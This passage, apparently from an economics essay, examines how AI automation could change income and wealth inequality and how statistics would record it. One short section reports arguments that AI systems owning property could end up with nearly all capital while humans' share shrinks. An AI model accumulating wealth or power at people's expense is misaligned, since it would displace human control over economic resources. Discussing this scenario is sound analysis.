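| Everyone, in proportion to their wages | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| Everyone, in equal amounts | 0 | 0.225 | 0.129 |

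For a rising capital share to increase personal inequality, ownership must be concentrated and the owners must also be rich. Milanovic illustrates the second condition with unemployment benefits, which have a Gini of about 0.9, as high as that of capital income, because most people receive none. But the recipients are mostly poor, so a larger share of benefits in total income lowers inequality. Milanovic (2017), in *Increasing Capital Income Share and Its Effect on Personal Income Inequality*, separates the two conditions by writing the concentration coefficient of an income source as its Gini multiplied by a correlation ratio. For capital income, the ratio is 1 if people rank in the same order by capital income as by total income, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

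### Why the effect has been small so far

Milanovic estimated these numbers from 138 household surveys in 17 rich countries, from the late 1960s to 2013. After 2000, capital income had an average Gini of about 0.9 and a correlation ratio of 0.51, which multiply to a coefficient of 0.46. The coefficient for labor was about 0.30, so an extra point of capital share raised the Gini by only about 0.16 points.

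Surveys miss a lot of capital income. US tax data for 2004 give a capital coefficient of 0.73, close to the 0.75 in the example. The same data put the Gini of market income at 0.55 and the capital share at 10%, which implies a labor coefficient of about 0.53. Raising the capital share by one percentage point would then have added 0.2 points to the Gini, half as much as in the example. The example is therefore closer to what might happen in a country with fairly equal wages and capital ownership as concentrated as in the US.

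These slopes are too small to account for much of the past rise in US inequality. Labor's share of US nonfarm business income has fallen by about 13 points since 1960, to the 52.8% that Reuters reported for the second quarter of 2026. At 0.2 Gini points per point of labor share, that fall would add less than 3 points to the Gini. In Cowell's figures, the US Gini rose by 7 points between 1974 and 2004 alone, when the labor share was roughly steady, so growing pay differences must have caused most of that rise.

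Cross-country studies disagree about the link between capital's share of income and personal inequality. Milanovic reports that Erik Bengtsson and Daniel Waldenström found a fairly strong link across fifteen rich countries, in some cases going back to the nineteenth century. Maura Francese and Carlos Mulas-Granados found a negligible link in data from the 1970s on, and traced most of the increase in inequality to wages. Bengtsson and Waldenström argue in *Capital Shares and Income Inequality* (2018) that the link changes over time with technology, institutions and the makeup of people's incomes. That seems right to me, and it means a weak link in the past is poor evidence about an economy that AI has transformed.

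One reason to expect a stronger link is that the coefficients won't stay the same. While wages are most of income, a well-paid lawyer with no shares outranks a modestly paid shopkeeper who inherited some. As the capital share rises, the shopkeeper overtakes the lawyer, and the ranking by total income moves closer to the ranking by capital income. At a capital share of 100%, the Gini of income equals the Gini of capital income. The straight-line calculation therefore understates large changes.

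The other reason is that capital ownership may become more concentrated. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) find that the change in the mix of wages and capital income has a small effect compared with automation's effect on ownership. In their model, automation raises the demand for capital, and people supply more only at a higher return. The return stays higher permanently, so people who already have fortunes accumulate wealth faster.

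They measure the result by the inverse Pareto exponent, η, which describes how concentrated income is at the very top of the distribution. The top 0.1% receive a fraction 0.1^(1−η) of the top 1%'s income. In their model, automation of routine jobs since 1980 raises η from 0.54 to 0.65, about 75% of the increase in the US data. This raises the top 0.1%'s share of the top 1%'s income from 35% to 45%. The exponent measures concentration among the rich well, but it contains no information about anyone else.

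### Who receives which kind of income

If AI's effect on inequality depends on who owns the capital, it makes sense to measure ownership directly. Milanovic (2025) gives an example with three people who receive 100, 40 and 2 from work and 50, 20 and 1 from capital. Their incomes are very unequal, but each person gets a third of their income from capital. If AI doubles capital income, the three totals rise from 150, 60 and 3 to 200, 80 and 4, and every relative measure of inequality stays the same.

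The economist Marco Ranaldi designed the income-factor concentration index to measure how much the mix of labor and capital income differs between rich and poor. Ranaldi and Milanović (2021) call this difference compositional inequality and use the index to measure it in *Capitalist systems and income inequality*. Their method compares three curves, all with people ranked by total income.

- The zero curve shows the capital income that the poorest p per cent would receive if everyone had the same mix. It is the Lorenz curve multiplied by the capital share.
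- The actual curve shows the capital income they do receive, as a share of all income.
- The maximum curve gives all the capital income to the richest people, who have no other income, until it runs out. Everyone else lives on wages.

The index is the area between the zero curve and the actual curve, divided by the area between the zero curve and the maximum curve. It is 0 when everyone has the same mix of capital and wage income, and 1 when the rich receive only capital income and everyone else receives only wages. For the ten people, the areas are 0.0506 and 0.0689, so the index is 0.73. Ranaldi and Milanović report 0.84 for Egypt in 2012 and 0.78 for Norway.

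The index equals (capital share × labor share × (C_K − C_L)) divided by twice the second area, so it is positive exactly when a higher capital share would raise the Gini. That makes it useful as a warning, but it shouldn't be used to follow an AI transition to the end, because it can fall while inequality rises. When the capital share in the ten-person society doubles to 60%, the Gini rises from 0.47 to 0.61 while the index falls from 0.73 to 0.69. If C_K and C_L stayed the same, the index would keep falling toward about 0.45 as wages disappeared, because everyone who owned capital would have nearly the same mix of capital and labor income, however unequal their incomes were.

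Across 47 countries between 1995 and 2018, Ranaldi and Milanović found that countries with higher compositional inequality usually had higher Ginis. Latin America and India are high on both. The Nordic countries combine high compositional inequality with low income inequality, and explanations for this differ. The 2021 paper finds that the Nordic exception shrinks when pensions from compulsory savings count as capital income, while Milanovic's 2025 article attributes the exception mainly to private pensions. Counting pensions as capital income makes retired people who live on a pension fund capitalists, though few of them are rich, so anyone who uses the index has to decide how to treat them.

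No country in the data combines very high income inequality with very similar mixes of capital and labor income across its population. China and the United States come closest. The United States does so partly because many of its best-paid workers also own a lot of capital, a pattern Milanovic calls homoploutia. Almost a third of the richest tenth of Americans by income are in both the top tenth of earners and the top tenth of capital owners. This group is about 3% of the population, but would be 1% if earnings and capital ownership were unrelated.

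If AI replaces highly paid work, such as law or software engineering, and the income goes to shareholders, many of the people who lose wages will also gain as shareholders. The Gini would then rise less than if the same money came from the wages of cleaners and drivers. Middle earners own few shares, so if AI replaced their work, gains from shares would make up for little of their lost wages.

### Trammell and Patel's forecast

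*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starts from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates over time because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. As long as machines need workers, adding machines makes each machine less valuable and each worker more valuable, so accumulation by the rich raises wages and corrects itself. They argue that once AI and robots can do all the work, this correction stops and the share of income going to capital rises toward 100%.

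Income inequality would then rise to the level of capital income inequality. They put the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They first used 0.83 for wealth, from a 2023 UBS report that is no longer online.) If everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75.

They expect it to go higher because people own different kinds of assets. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house doesn't help build or run robots. Companies would gain the most, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. The richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6% and the bottom half own 1%. (International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) also reports that the richest 1% own more than half.) If everyone within each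 group owned the same amount, the Gini for share ownership would be 0.90.

This figure is a lower bound, although Trammell and Patel say it isn't. Giving everyone in a group the group's average is the same as a series of transfers from people with more shares to people with fewer, and such transfers can't raise the Gini. The true figure must therefore be at least 0.90, apart from rounding.

After full automation, they suggest, the income Gini might settle at "say, 0.95". That is what it would be if 5% of people shared all the income equally and everyone else had none. The highest Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. The figure of 0.95 is an illustration rather than the output of a model, and for the Gini to stay there, four conditions must hold:

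1. Everyone pays the same tax rate.
2. Nobody suffers a sudden loss of wealth.
3. Everyone saves the same fraction of their income.
4. Everyone earns the same return.

Trammell and Patel expect the last two to fail because the rich save more and have access to private companies that small investors can't buy into. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If those differences persisted and no government redistributed, the Gini would climb from 0.95 toward 1. This forecast concerns only relative inequality. They note that people might still work and that wages could be very high in absolute terms.

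### The replies

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects that a rising capital share doesn't have to reach 100%, and he gives two ways it could. In one, capital is a perfect substitute for labor, so there is nothing left that people do comparatively well. In the other, people keep earning something but capital grows without limit. This requires the return on one more machine to always exceed depreciation (the rate at which machines lose value) plus the return savers demand for waiting, however many machines exist. Fast progress makes this harder, because each new generation of chips makes the previous one obsolete. If depreciation is 30% a year and savers want 3%, the return would have to stay above 33%. If it fell to that level, accumulation would stop, with the capital share at perhaps 70% or 80%.

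This is a good objection to the claim that wages will vanish as a share of income, but it matters less for inequality than it seems. Even if the capital share reaches only 70%, the coefficients from the earlier example give a Gini of 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.63, equal to South Africa's record. Albrecht uses the capital share as a stand-in for inequality and admits that this is a big assumption.

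The formula should also use capital's share of income after depreciation, because money spent replacing obsolete chips isn't income for anyone. Suppose output is 100 and 60 goes to capital, but 25 of that only replaces worn-out or outdated equipment. Net income is then 75, and capital gets 35 of it, or 47% rather than 60%. The published labor share of nonfarm business income is a share of gross output, so it will overstate the shift toward owners if AI equipment wears out faster than older equipment did.

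The other dispute is over the remedy. Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive, global tax on capital. Albrecht replies that savers will supply capital only if the after-tax return meets their requirement, so a tax would reduce capital and wages, and workers would end up bearing it. This argument depends on savers supplying any amount of capital at one fixed return. In the model of Moll and colleagues, they supply more only at a higher return, so owners would bear part of the tax. The argument also depends on workers still earning substantial wages. If labor earns almost nothing, the drawback of the tax is slower growth, which Trammell and Patel consider worth accepting.

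In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the essay's conclusion follows from its premises but rejects the premises. He lists several that the essay leaves unstated, including that people remain the main owners of capital, that they stay in control of their investments, and that governments respect property claims of any size. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would end up with nearly all of it. He also doubts that inequality would be a problem in itself if everyone were enormously rich, though he takes seriously the worry that wealth buys political power.

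Every inequality measure in use has a problem if AI systems become owners of capital. Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which AI systems accumulate capital alongside people. Inequality among people might rise at first and then fall as the human economy stagnated and its share of the total shrank toward zero. A statistical office that calculated the Gini coefficient only among people would report that fall as an improvement. To show the decline, it would also need to publish the share of output that people receive.

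### A variance formula, and whether measures move together

Growiec and colleagues work with the variance instead of the Gini. They divide each person's income by the mean and take the variance of the result, which equals the square of the coefficient of variation. With two sources of income, and leaving out taxes and foreign ownership, their formula becomes

variance = k²V_K + h²V_L + 2khCov,

where k and h are the capital and labor shares, V_K and V_L are the variances of capital and labor income, each divided by its own mean, and Cov is their covariance. Their full version has a separate term for income from AI services, which they expect to be the most unequally distributed of all. For the ten people V_K is 4.84, V_L is 0.38 and Cov is 1.21, so the variance is 0.436 + 0.185 + 0.507 = 1.128. The covariance term is the largest, because the richest person has both the highest wage and most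 of the capital. As k approaches 1, the other terms disappear and only V_K is left.

They expect the main inequality measures to move broadly in parallel, but allow for some important discrepancies. The ten-person society shows what this could look like if ownership patterns stay fixed.

| Capital share | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.466 | 0.611 | 0.803 |
| Top 10% share | 40% | 55% | 75% |
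| Theil index | 0.402 | 0.742 | 1.419 |
| Variance of relative income | 1.128 | 2.384 | 4.844 |
| MLD | 0.372 | 0.699 | infinite |
| Palma ratio | 2.86 | 6.88 | infinite |

All six measures rise, as Growiec and colleagues expect. They have to, because the Lorenz curve moves down along its whole length, but they rise by very different amounts. When the capital share doubles, the Gini grows by 31% and the variance by 111%. When the capital share reaches 100%, the MLD and the Palma ratio become infinite because four people have no income.

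The agreement is less reliable for policy. Growiec and colleagues write that a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, has no effect on the variance by itself and changes the Gini only slightly. The payment does leave the variance in dollars unchanged, but it lowers the relative variance that they define. If each of the ten people receives an extra 20, the mean doubles, the Gini halves to 0.233 and the relative variance falls by three quarters, to 0.282. As they say, how the government funds the transfer also matters, but the payment itself considerably reduces inequality on any relative measure.

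Their main policy conclusion still holds. In a fully automated economy, only policies that give everyone a stake in capital, or that tax capital income and share the proceeds, can reduce inequality much. Suppose the ten people live entirely on capital income, and a 50% tax on it pays for an equal transfer without reducing total income. The Gini falls from 0.803 to 0.402, lower than the 0.466 they started with, and the MLD falls from infinity to 0.29. Market income, measured before the tax, would still have a Gini of 0.803, because only a transfer of ownership changes inequality of wealth and market income.

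### Why wealth defeats some measures

The distribution of wealth could give an early sign of where AI income will go, since it shows who will receive the profits. But several standard inequality measures fail when applied to wealth, because many people have none or owe more than they own. According to Trammell and Patel, this is true of about 25% of Americans.

As with incomes, a single zero makes the MLD infinite. It also makes Atkinson's equivalent income zero for any ε of 1 or more, so the Atkinson index equals 1. The Theil index is still defined when there are zeros, because r ln r approaches zero as r does, but it is undefined for negative values, because a negative number has no logarithm.

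The Gini can be calculated when some people have negative wealth, but it can then exceed 1. Suppose the ten people have wealth of −30, −10, 0, 0, 5, 10, 15, 30, 60 and 120, a total of 200. The rank formula gives a Gini of 1.02, even though the richest person has only 60% of the total. If that person owned all 200 and the others had nothing, the Gini would be lower, at 0.9. The three richest people together own 105% of the total, and the Palma ratio is −3.

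| Measure | If some people have zero wealth | If some people have negative wealth |
|---|---|---|
| MLD | infinite | undefined |
| Atkinson index, ε of 1 or more | equals 1 | undefined or meaningless |
| Atkinson index, ε below 1 | works | undefined |
| Theil index | works | undefined |
| Gini coefficient | works | can exceed 1 |
| Palma ratio | infinite if the poorest 40% have nothing | can be negative |
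| Variance of relative wealth | works | works, with no upper limit |
| Top 1% share | works | works |

The same problem affects one of Growiec and colleagues' formulas. Besides the variance of incomes, they use the variance of the logarithm of what people own, which is undefined when a quarter of the population owns nothing.

Analysts mostly respond by using top shares and the share of the bottom half. Another option is to keep the Gini and include people with no capital income. Milanovic and Ranaldi (2026) do this in *Capitalization of the World* for income from property, including private pensions, in countries that contained 58% of the world's people in 2020. The Gini fell from 97.3 in 2000 to 94.3 in 2020, on a scale of 100, mainly because capital income grew rapidly in China.

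With a Gini that high, a small change in it can hide a large change in how many people receive capital income. Milanovic and Ranaldi therefore also count people, and find that the share with more than $100 a year from capital rose from 12% to 27%. They chose the $100 threshold partly because surveys record many trivial amounts, such as a dollar or two of interest, that would make ownership look more widespread than it is. In 2020, 58% of people still had no capital income. Such a count would be a useful addition to AI statistics, since it is easy to understand and the share of people with no capital income can't exceed 100%.

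The absolute Gini is a reasonable choice for a single index that can handle debts. It doesn't divide by the mean, so it avoids the worst problem with negative wealth, which is that the ordinary Gini grows without limit as total wealth approaches zero. In the example above, the absolute Gini is 20.4. Its drawback is that it rises whenever everyone's wealth grows by the same proportion.

### American wealth in 2026

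The top 1% of US households held 32.5% of household wealth in the Federal Reserve's latest quarterly estimates, the highest share since the series began in 1989. The bottom half held 2.3%, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026), which reports both figures. The average household in the top 1% therefore has about 700 times the wealth of the average household in the bottom half. The top 1% share was 30.8% in the third quarter of 2024 and 31.7% a year later, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (FRED, 2026).

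The top 1% owned 31.7% of wealth, roughly as much as the bottom 90% combined, CBS News noted. This implies that the top 10% held about two thirds of all wealth, well above the 59% that Barr gives from the same accounts and closer to the 71.2% in the economists' survey. Barr's figure may be lower because it ranks households by income, a breakdown the Federal Reserve also publishes, as its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes. Some people with large fortunes have modest incomes, so the richest tenth by income own less than the richest tenth by wealth. Comparisons of wealth shares over time are reliable only if both figures rank households the same way.

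Wealth has also become more concentrated within the top 1%. Since 2019 the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown 68% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*). In the first quarter of 2026 the top 0.1%, a tenth of the households in the top 1%, held $25.1 trillion of the larger group's $55.0 trillion, or 46% (FRED, 2026, *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* and *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*).

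Rising share prices can explain much of this, and those prices may reflect expected AI profits that nobody has yet received as income. If the profits arrive, they will go to people in roughly these proportions, or more unequally if company shares outperform houses. If the profits don't arrive, the wealth shares will fall back with no change in what most households earn or spend.

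## What the available data record, and how soon

Inequality statistics differ in whether they include gains on unsold shares. Suppose a founder owns 40% of a private AI company. Over one year, investors raise their valuation of the company from $10 billion to $30 billion, so the founder's stake grows from $4 billion to $12 billion. The company makes $500 million after tax and keeps all of it, and the founder's share of that profit is $200 million. The founder takes a salary of $300,000 and sells no shares.

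| Source | What it records that year | What it records when the founder sells shares |
|---|---|---|
| US household income survey | At most the $300,000 salary | Nothing |
| Tax records | $300,000 | The whole gain on the shares sold |
| Distributional national accounts | $300,000, plus up to $200 million of retained profit | Nothing |
| Wealth accounts | A stake worth $8 billion more | Cash in place of shares, minus tax |

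The survey will probably never reach the founder. If it did, it would record a salary of $300,000, only a little above the $261,300 threshold for the top tenth of US households, so one of the richest people in the country would look like an ordinary high earner.

Tax records cover the rich much better, but they include a capital gain only when someone sells. Some owners never sell, since they can borrow against their shares or leave them to heirs, who under US law owe no tax on the growth up to the owner's death. *The Distribution of Capital Gains in the United States* (Campbell, Robbins and Wylde, 2024) uses internal tax data to compare total gains with reported ones. Americans accrued $116 trillion in capital gains from 1954 to 2021, and less than 20% of that appeared on tax returns. When an owner does sell, that year's return shows a gain that may have built up over decades.

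Distributional national accounts start from tax returns, add the income missing from them until the total equals national income, and divide that total among people. National income excludes capital gains but includes the profits that companies retain, so the accounts include the founder's $200 million but not the other $7.8 billion. A company that was still losing money would reduce its founder's income in the accounts, even while its valuation tripled.

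Statisticians also have to guess whose profits these are, because the United States has no register linking companies to all their owners. They mostly assign retained profits to people who report dividends or sales of shares, and this founder reports neither. The problem is common among the very richest Americans. Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns and found that the corporations they owned paid relatively little in dividends.

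Only wealth accounts record the full $8 billion. The Federal Reserve builds its accounts partly on a survey of household finances, which runs every three years and covers closely held businesses (Equitable Growth, 2020). The Fed estimates the quarters between surveys. A private company's value is also an estimate, often based on the price investors last paid for a stake, and it can fall to zero before anyone sells.

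### Should the $8 billion count as income?

Many tax economists define income as what a person consumes plus the change in their wealth. By this definition, named after Robert Haig and Henry Simons, the founder earned over $8 billion. Campbell and colleagues estimated that the top 1% in the US received 45.3% of all capital gains between 2002 and 2021, and that including these gains raised their share of income from 18% to 21%.

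Splinter, an economist at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, objects that gains reflect volatile asset prices rather than current production, and that counting them records future capital income early. If investors expect the founder's stake to pay $400 million a year forever and want a 5% return, they will value it at $8 billion. The Haig–Simons definition counts the $8 billion as income now, then counts the $400 million again each year as it is paid.

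Another difficulty is that when interest rates fall, a bond that pays $100 a year becomes more valuable, but an owner who never sells still gets $100 a year. Campbell and colleagues accept this and leave out gains on bonds. They argue that rising profits explain much of the growth in share prices, and if so, shareholders really are richer.

Both positions are reasonable, and the choice has a large effect. According to Equitable Growth's *Accounting for capital gains in income significantly increases U.S. inequality*, the income share of the top tenth of households rose by 1.1 percentage points between 2002 and 2021 in the US government's own distributional series, and by 5 points once capital gains were added. The safest course is to publish both measures, since a widening gap between them would show how much of an AI boom still consists of unrealized gains.

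### What British surveys missed

Jenkins and colleagues measured how much surveys miss by applying the definitions used in British tax data to a household survey, which made the two comparable. They found that British surveys had become worse at capturing the richest people's incomes, probably more because rich people understate their incomes than because they refuse to take part.

The government replaced some top incomes in its survey with figures from tax records, but only for the richest 0.5% at most. Jenkins and colleagues concluded that it should do this for the top 3% to 5%. Their method put the top 1% share of gross income in 2010–11 at 12.9%, compared with 11.6% under the government's method. Without the government's partial correction, the survey would probably have understated the share by more.

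The UK's statistical office then tested similar corrections and got a Gini about two points higher. By Alvaredo's formula, the top 1%'s share of income would have to rise by about three points to increase the Gini that much, if the Gini among everyone else were 0.35. The corrected Gini also rose between 2010–11 and 2015–16, while the uncorrected one fell.

Tax data also introduce errors. The government corrects its survey with the previous year's tax records because the current ones aren't ready, so the correction would be too small in a year when top incomes jumped. Rich people can also choose when to take income. The corrected Gini fell between 2009–10 and 2010–11 largely because people had timed their income around a change in the top tax rate.

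Neither British source would record the founder's gain. Andrew Summers, who teaches law at the London School of Economics, pointed out after a similar American debate in 2019 that British income statistics leave out capital gains and retained profits. In one year, they left out £34 billion of gains that went to 9,000 people, an average of nearly £3.8 million each.

### The dispute over the American top 1%

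Tax returns cover only about 60% of US national income, according to *Income Inequality in the United States* (Auten and Splinter 2024), so estimates of the top 1%'s share depend on how researchers allocate the rest. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman think the share rose greatly, while Auten and Splinter think it rose moderately before tax and hardly at all after tax.

| Top 1% share of national income | Piketty, Saez and Zucman | Auten and Splinter |
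|---|---|---|
| Before tax, 2019 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| Rise before tax, 1979–2019 | 8.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Rise after taxes and transfers, 1979–2019 | 6.6 points | 1.4 points |

The two teams agree that income reported on tax returns has become much more concentrated. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) trace about three quarters of the remaining disagreement to eight choices, six of which concern income before tax. Each item's effect on the top 1% share is its size multiplied by the difference between the shares of that item that the two teams assign to the top 1%.

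| Income missing from tax returns, 2019 | Size, as a share of national income | Share to top 1%, Piketty and colleagues | Share to top 1%, Auten and Splinter | Effect on top 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership profits hidden by fast write-offs | 2.2% | 65% | 11% | 1.2 points |
| Untaxed profits of S-corporations | 1.7% | 56% | 28% | 0.5 points |
| Underreported income | 4.6% | 28% | 11% | 0.8 points |
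| Income inside retirement accounts | 6.7% | 10% | 6% | 0.3 points |
| Retained profits of ordinary corporations | 3.1% | 33% | 28% | 0.2 points |
| Sales taxes, excises and tariffs | 6.6% | 19% | 7% | 0.8 points |

Owners of partnerships and S-corporations pay the tax on their businesses' profits themselves. Tax law lets these businesses deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out, so their taxable profits are lower than their real ones. National accounts add the difference back. In 2019 the difference was $411 billion for partnerships and slightly negative for sole proprietorships, such as those of self-employed drivers. Auten and Splinter nevertheless allocate 78% of the combined total according to deductions claimed by sole proprietors, who are much less rich than partners.

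Auten and Splinter published a reply to an earlier version of this comment in 2025. In the abstract on Splinter's website, they say that Piketty and colleagues use "problematic back-of-the-envelope estimates", and that their own method better fits the actual distribution of partnership depreciation and what special audits found about underreported income. But Piketty and colleagues' criticism looks strong on partnerships. When they varied their assumptions about who owns partnerships and whether reported losses are real, the top 1% always received between 55% and 72% of the hidden profits, far above 11%.

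Other differences are matters of definition. For income after tax, Auten and Splinter treat half of government spending on things like defense, police and schools as an equal payment to everyone, worth $4,500 a person in 2019. Piketty and colleagues allocate this spending in a way that leaves the distribution unchanged. Auten and Splinter's choice alone lowers the after-tax share of the top 1% by 1.4 percentage points.

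Piketty and colleagues concede that people can legitimately disagree about the founder's case. They raise the estimated shareholdings of the 400 richest Americans to match the Forbes list, which attributes to those people some of their companies' retained profits. Auten and Splinter rely on reported dividends and realized gains. In 2019, Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin, Warren Buffett, Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg together had claims on about $16 billion of corporate profits, and Auten and Splinter's method attributes almost none of it to them. But both methods would probably miss a founder with a $500 million stake, who would fall below the Forbes cutoff.

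An AI boom could widen the dispute. Data centers are full of equipment, and if partnerships own more of them, more profit will be missing from tax returns and fall into the category that the two teams allocate most differently. Even the lower series, Auten and Splinter's, has started to rise. Their extension to 2022 shows the top 1% share up about another percentage point since 2019, both before and after tax.

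*Measuring Income and Income Inequality* (Clarke and Kopczuk, 2025) does not favor either tax data or broader measures of income. It points out that tax data record real individuals' incomes but cover a shrinking share of income, while broader measures require contestable assumptions about who receives the rest.

### When one household moves the index

Suppose a survey does reach a very rich household, adding one with an income of $100 million to a sample of 10,000 households with an average income of $100,000. The starting values below are roughly those of the United States, and the other values are calculated from them.

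| Measure | Without the rich household | With it |
|---|---|---|
| p90/p10 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Mean log deviation (MLD) | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Top 1% share | 10% | 18% |
| Theil index | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Half the squared coefficient of variation | 0.8 | 42 |

In a country of 130 million households, each household in a survey sample of 10,000 represents about 13,000. When one sampled household has an income of $100 million, the estimates will include about 13,000 households with that income. If next year's sample contains none, the Theil index will halve.

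This instability follows from the shape of top incomes, which usually resembles a Pareto distribution. Above some threshold, the fraction of people with more than x is (threshold/x)^a. A lower exponent a means a heavier tail. Among the people in the tail,

Gini = 1/(2a − 1),

Theil = ln((a − 1)/a) + 1/(a − 1),

and half the squared coefficient of variation is 1/(2a(a − 2)) if a is above 2. If a is 2 or less, it is infinite.

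| Exponent a | Gini | Theil index | Half the squared coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.31 | infinite |
| 1.85 | 0.37 | 0.40 | infinite |
| 1.54 | 0.48 | 0.80 | infinite |

The last two rows match the change that Moll and colleagues attribute to automation since 1980 (their inverse exponent η is 1/a). From the first to the second, the Gini within the tail rises by 30% and the Theil index doubles. Any sample gives a finite value for the third index, but that value depends mostly on the richest person in the sample and tends to grow with sample size. The usual margins of error for the Gini and the Theil index are also unreliable when a is 2 or less, because they assume a finite variance.

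Some researchers respond by dropping the top and bottom 1% of the sample. Jenkins objects that this removes real changes along with the noise. He prefers the method Cowell and Flachaire proposed in 2007, which keeps the observed incomes for most of the population, fits a Pareto distribution to the highest ones, and calculates the index from both. Each top income then affects the index through its logarithm. Suppose ten people in a sample earn more than a threshold of $200,000, with incomes of 210, 225, 240, 260, 285, 320, 370, 450, 630 and 2,000 thousand dollars. The usual estimate of the Pareto parameter a is ten divided by the sum of the logarithms of each income divided by the threshold, which is 1.58. If the richest person's income doubles to $4 million, the estimate falls only to 1.43, while the average income of the ten rises by 40%.

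The remedy doesn't work for an index that is infinite for the fitted tail. It also can't recover income that a source never recorded, so the calculation still counts the founder's income as $300,000.

### Benefits that never become income

Some of AI's benefits don't reach people as income. If a free chatbot drafts a letter that would have cost $50, the person is better off, but measured output falls by $50. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a service is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for generative AI by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up the tools for a month. The average answer was $98, or $97 billion for about 82 million users over 2024.

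The effect on inequality depends on who benefits, which a total like $97 billion doesn't show. If a chatbot is worth 2 units to everyone in the ten-person society, adding that to their incomes lowers the Gini from 0.466 to 0.424. If it is worth 10% of each person's income, the Gini doesn't change. If it is worth 4 units to each of the richest five and nothing to the others, the Gini rises slightly to 0.469.

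Surveys of value are also biased. A poor person will usually accept less money than a rich person to give up the same help, because the money matters more to them. Adding the answers to income would therefore record a smaller benefit for the poor person, even if the chatbot helped them more. Clarke and Kopczuk raise a similar problem with every broad definition of income. Once statisticians add unpaid housework, they can also add leisure, health and sleep, and each needs a price that no market sets. It seems better to publish use and estimated value by income group next to the income statistics than to merge them.

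Prices can also change at different rates for rich and poor. Xavier Jaravel (2019), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, found that between 2004 and 2015 prices in American shops rose about two thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly for high-income households than for low-income ones, partly because companies developed more new products for the growing number of rich customers. Over eleven years, that widened the real gap for those goods by about 7%. An inequality measure that uses one price index for everyone misses this difference. If AI mainly made software, legal advice and design cheaper while rents kept rising, real inequality would grow faster than the published figures show.

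### How long the figures take

If past delays continue, the main American series will show what happened in 2026 at very different times.

| Series | Usual delay | Likely to cover 2026 by |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve wealth accounts | About three months after each quarter | Spring 2027 |
| Census Bureau income survey | About nine months | September 2027 |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis income distribution | About 18 months | Mid-2028 |
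| Auten and Splinter's estimates | About three years | 2029 |
| Congressional Budget Office income distribution | Over three years | 2030 |

The Census Bureau published its report on 2024 incomes in September 2025 (Conversable Economist, 2025). The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the US national accounts, released its income distribution for 2024 in June 2026. According to Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024* (2026), wages for the bottom 90% had grown faster since 2019 than before, but interest, dividends and business income at the top had grown too, so inequality did not fall. In April 2026 the Tax Foundation was still analyzing the Congressional Budget Office's figures for 2022. The World Inequality Lab published its main global report in 2018, 2022 and 2026.

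One academic project is much faster, publishing estimates for each US income group within hours of every quarterly release of the national accounts. It does this by distributing the new national totals for wages, profits and so on largely according to older detailed data. That works well when ownership changes slowly. If AI profits went to a new group of owners, the quick figures would assign those profits to the old owners until new tax data arrived.

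The data series published soonest rely most on assumptions about who receives the money. A government that wants an early warning will have to act on wealth accounts and quarterly estimates, and should expect to revise its view two or three years later.

### How one could tell that AI was responsible

As with Kandasamy's index, a rise in the Gini alone doesn't show that AI caused it, even if the data are good. Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without AI by comparing people whose work it affected with similar people whose work it didn't, before and after it arrived.

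Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that hit a whole company. Pay had changed little. A wage inequality index would miss most of this loss, because people who aren't hired have no wage and drop out of the calculation. Differences between occupations other than AI exposure could explain some of the fall, though. For example, software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and might have cut back anyway.

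*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025) used a stronger design, linking a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of earnings and hours. It compared workers in the same occupation whose employers did and did not encourage chatbot use. It found no significant effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. The data end in 2024, when AI systems could do far less than they can now, so the study is more useful as a model for later research than as a forecast.

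Researchers can use such estimates to calculate AI's effect on an inequality measure by removing the estimated effect from each person's income and recalculating the measure. Suppose a study of the ten-person society finds that AI raised one person's income by 20%, to 30, and cut another's by 20%, to 8. Without AI, they would have had 25 and 10. The Gini would have been 0.450 instead of 0.466, so AI added 0.016. Researchers can use the same two lists of incomes, with and without AI, to calculate its effect on any other index.

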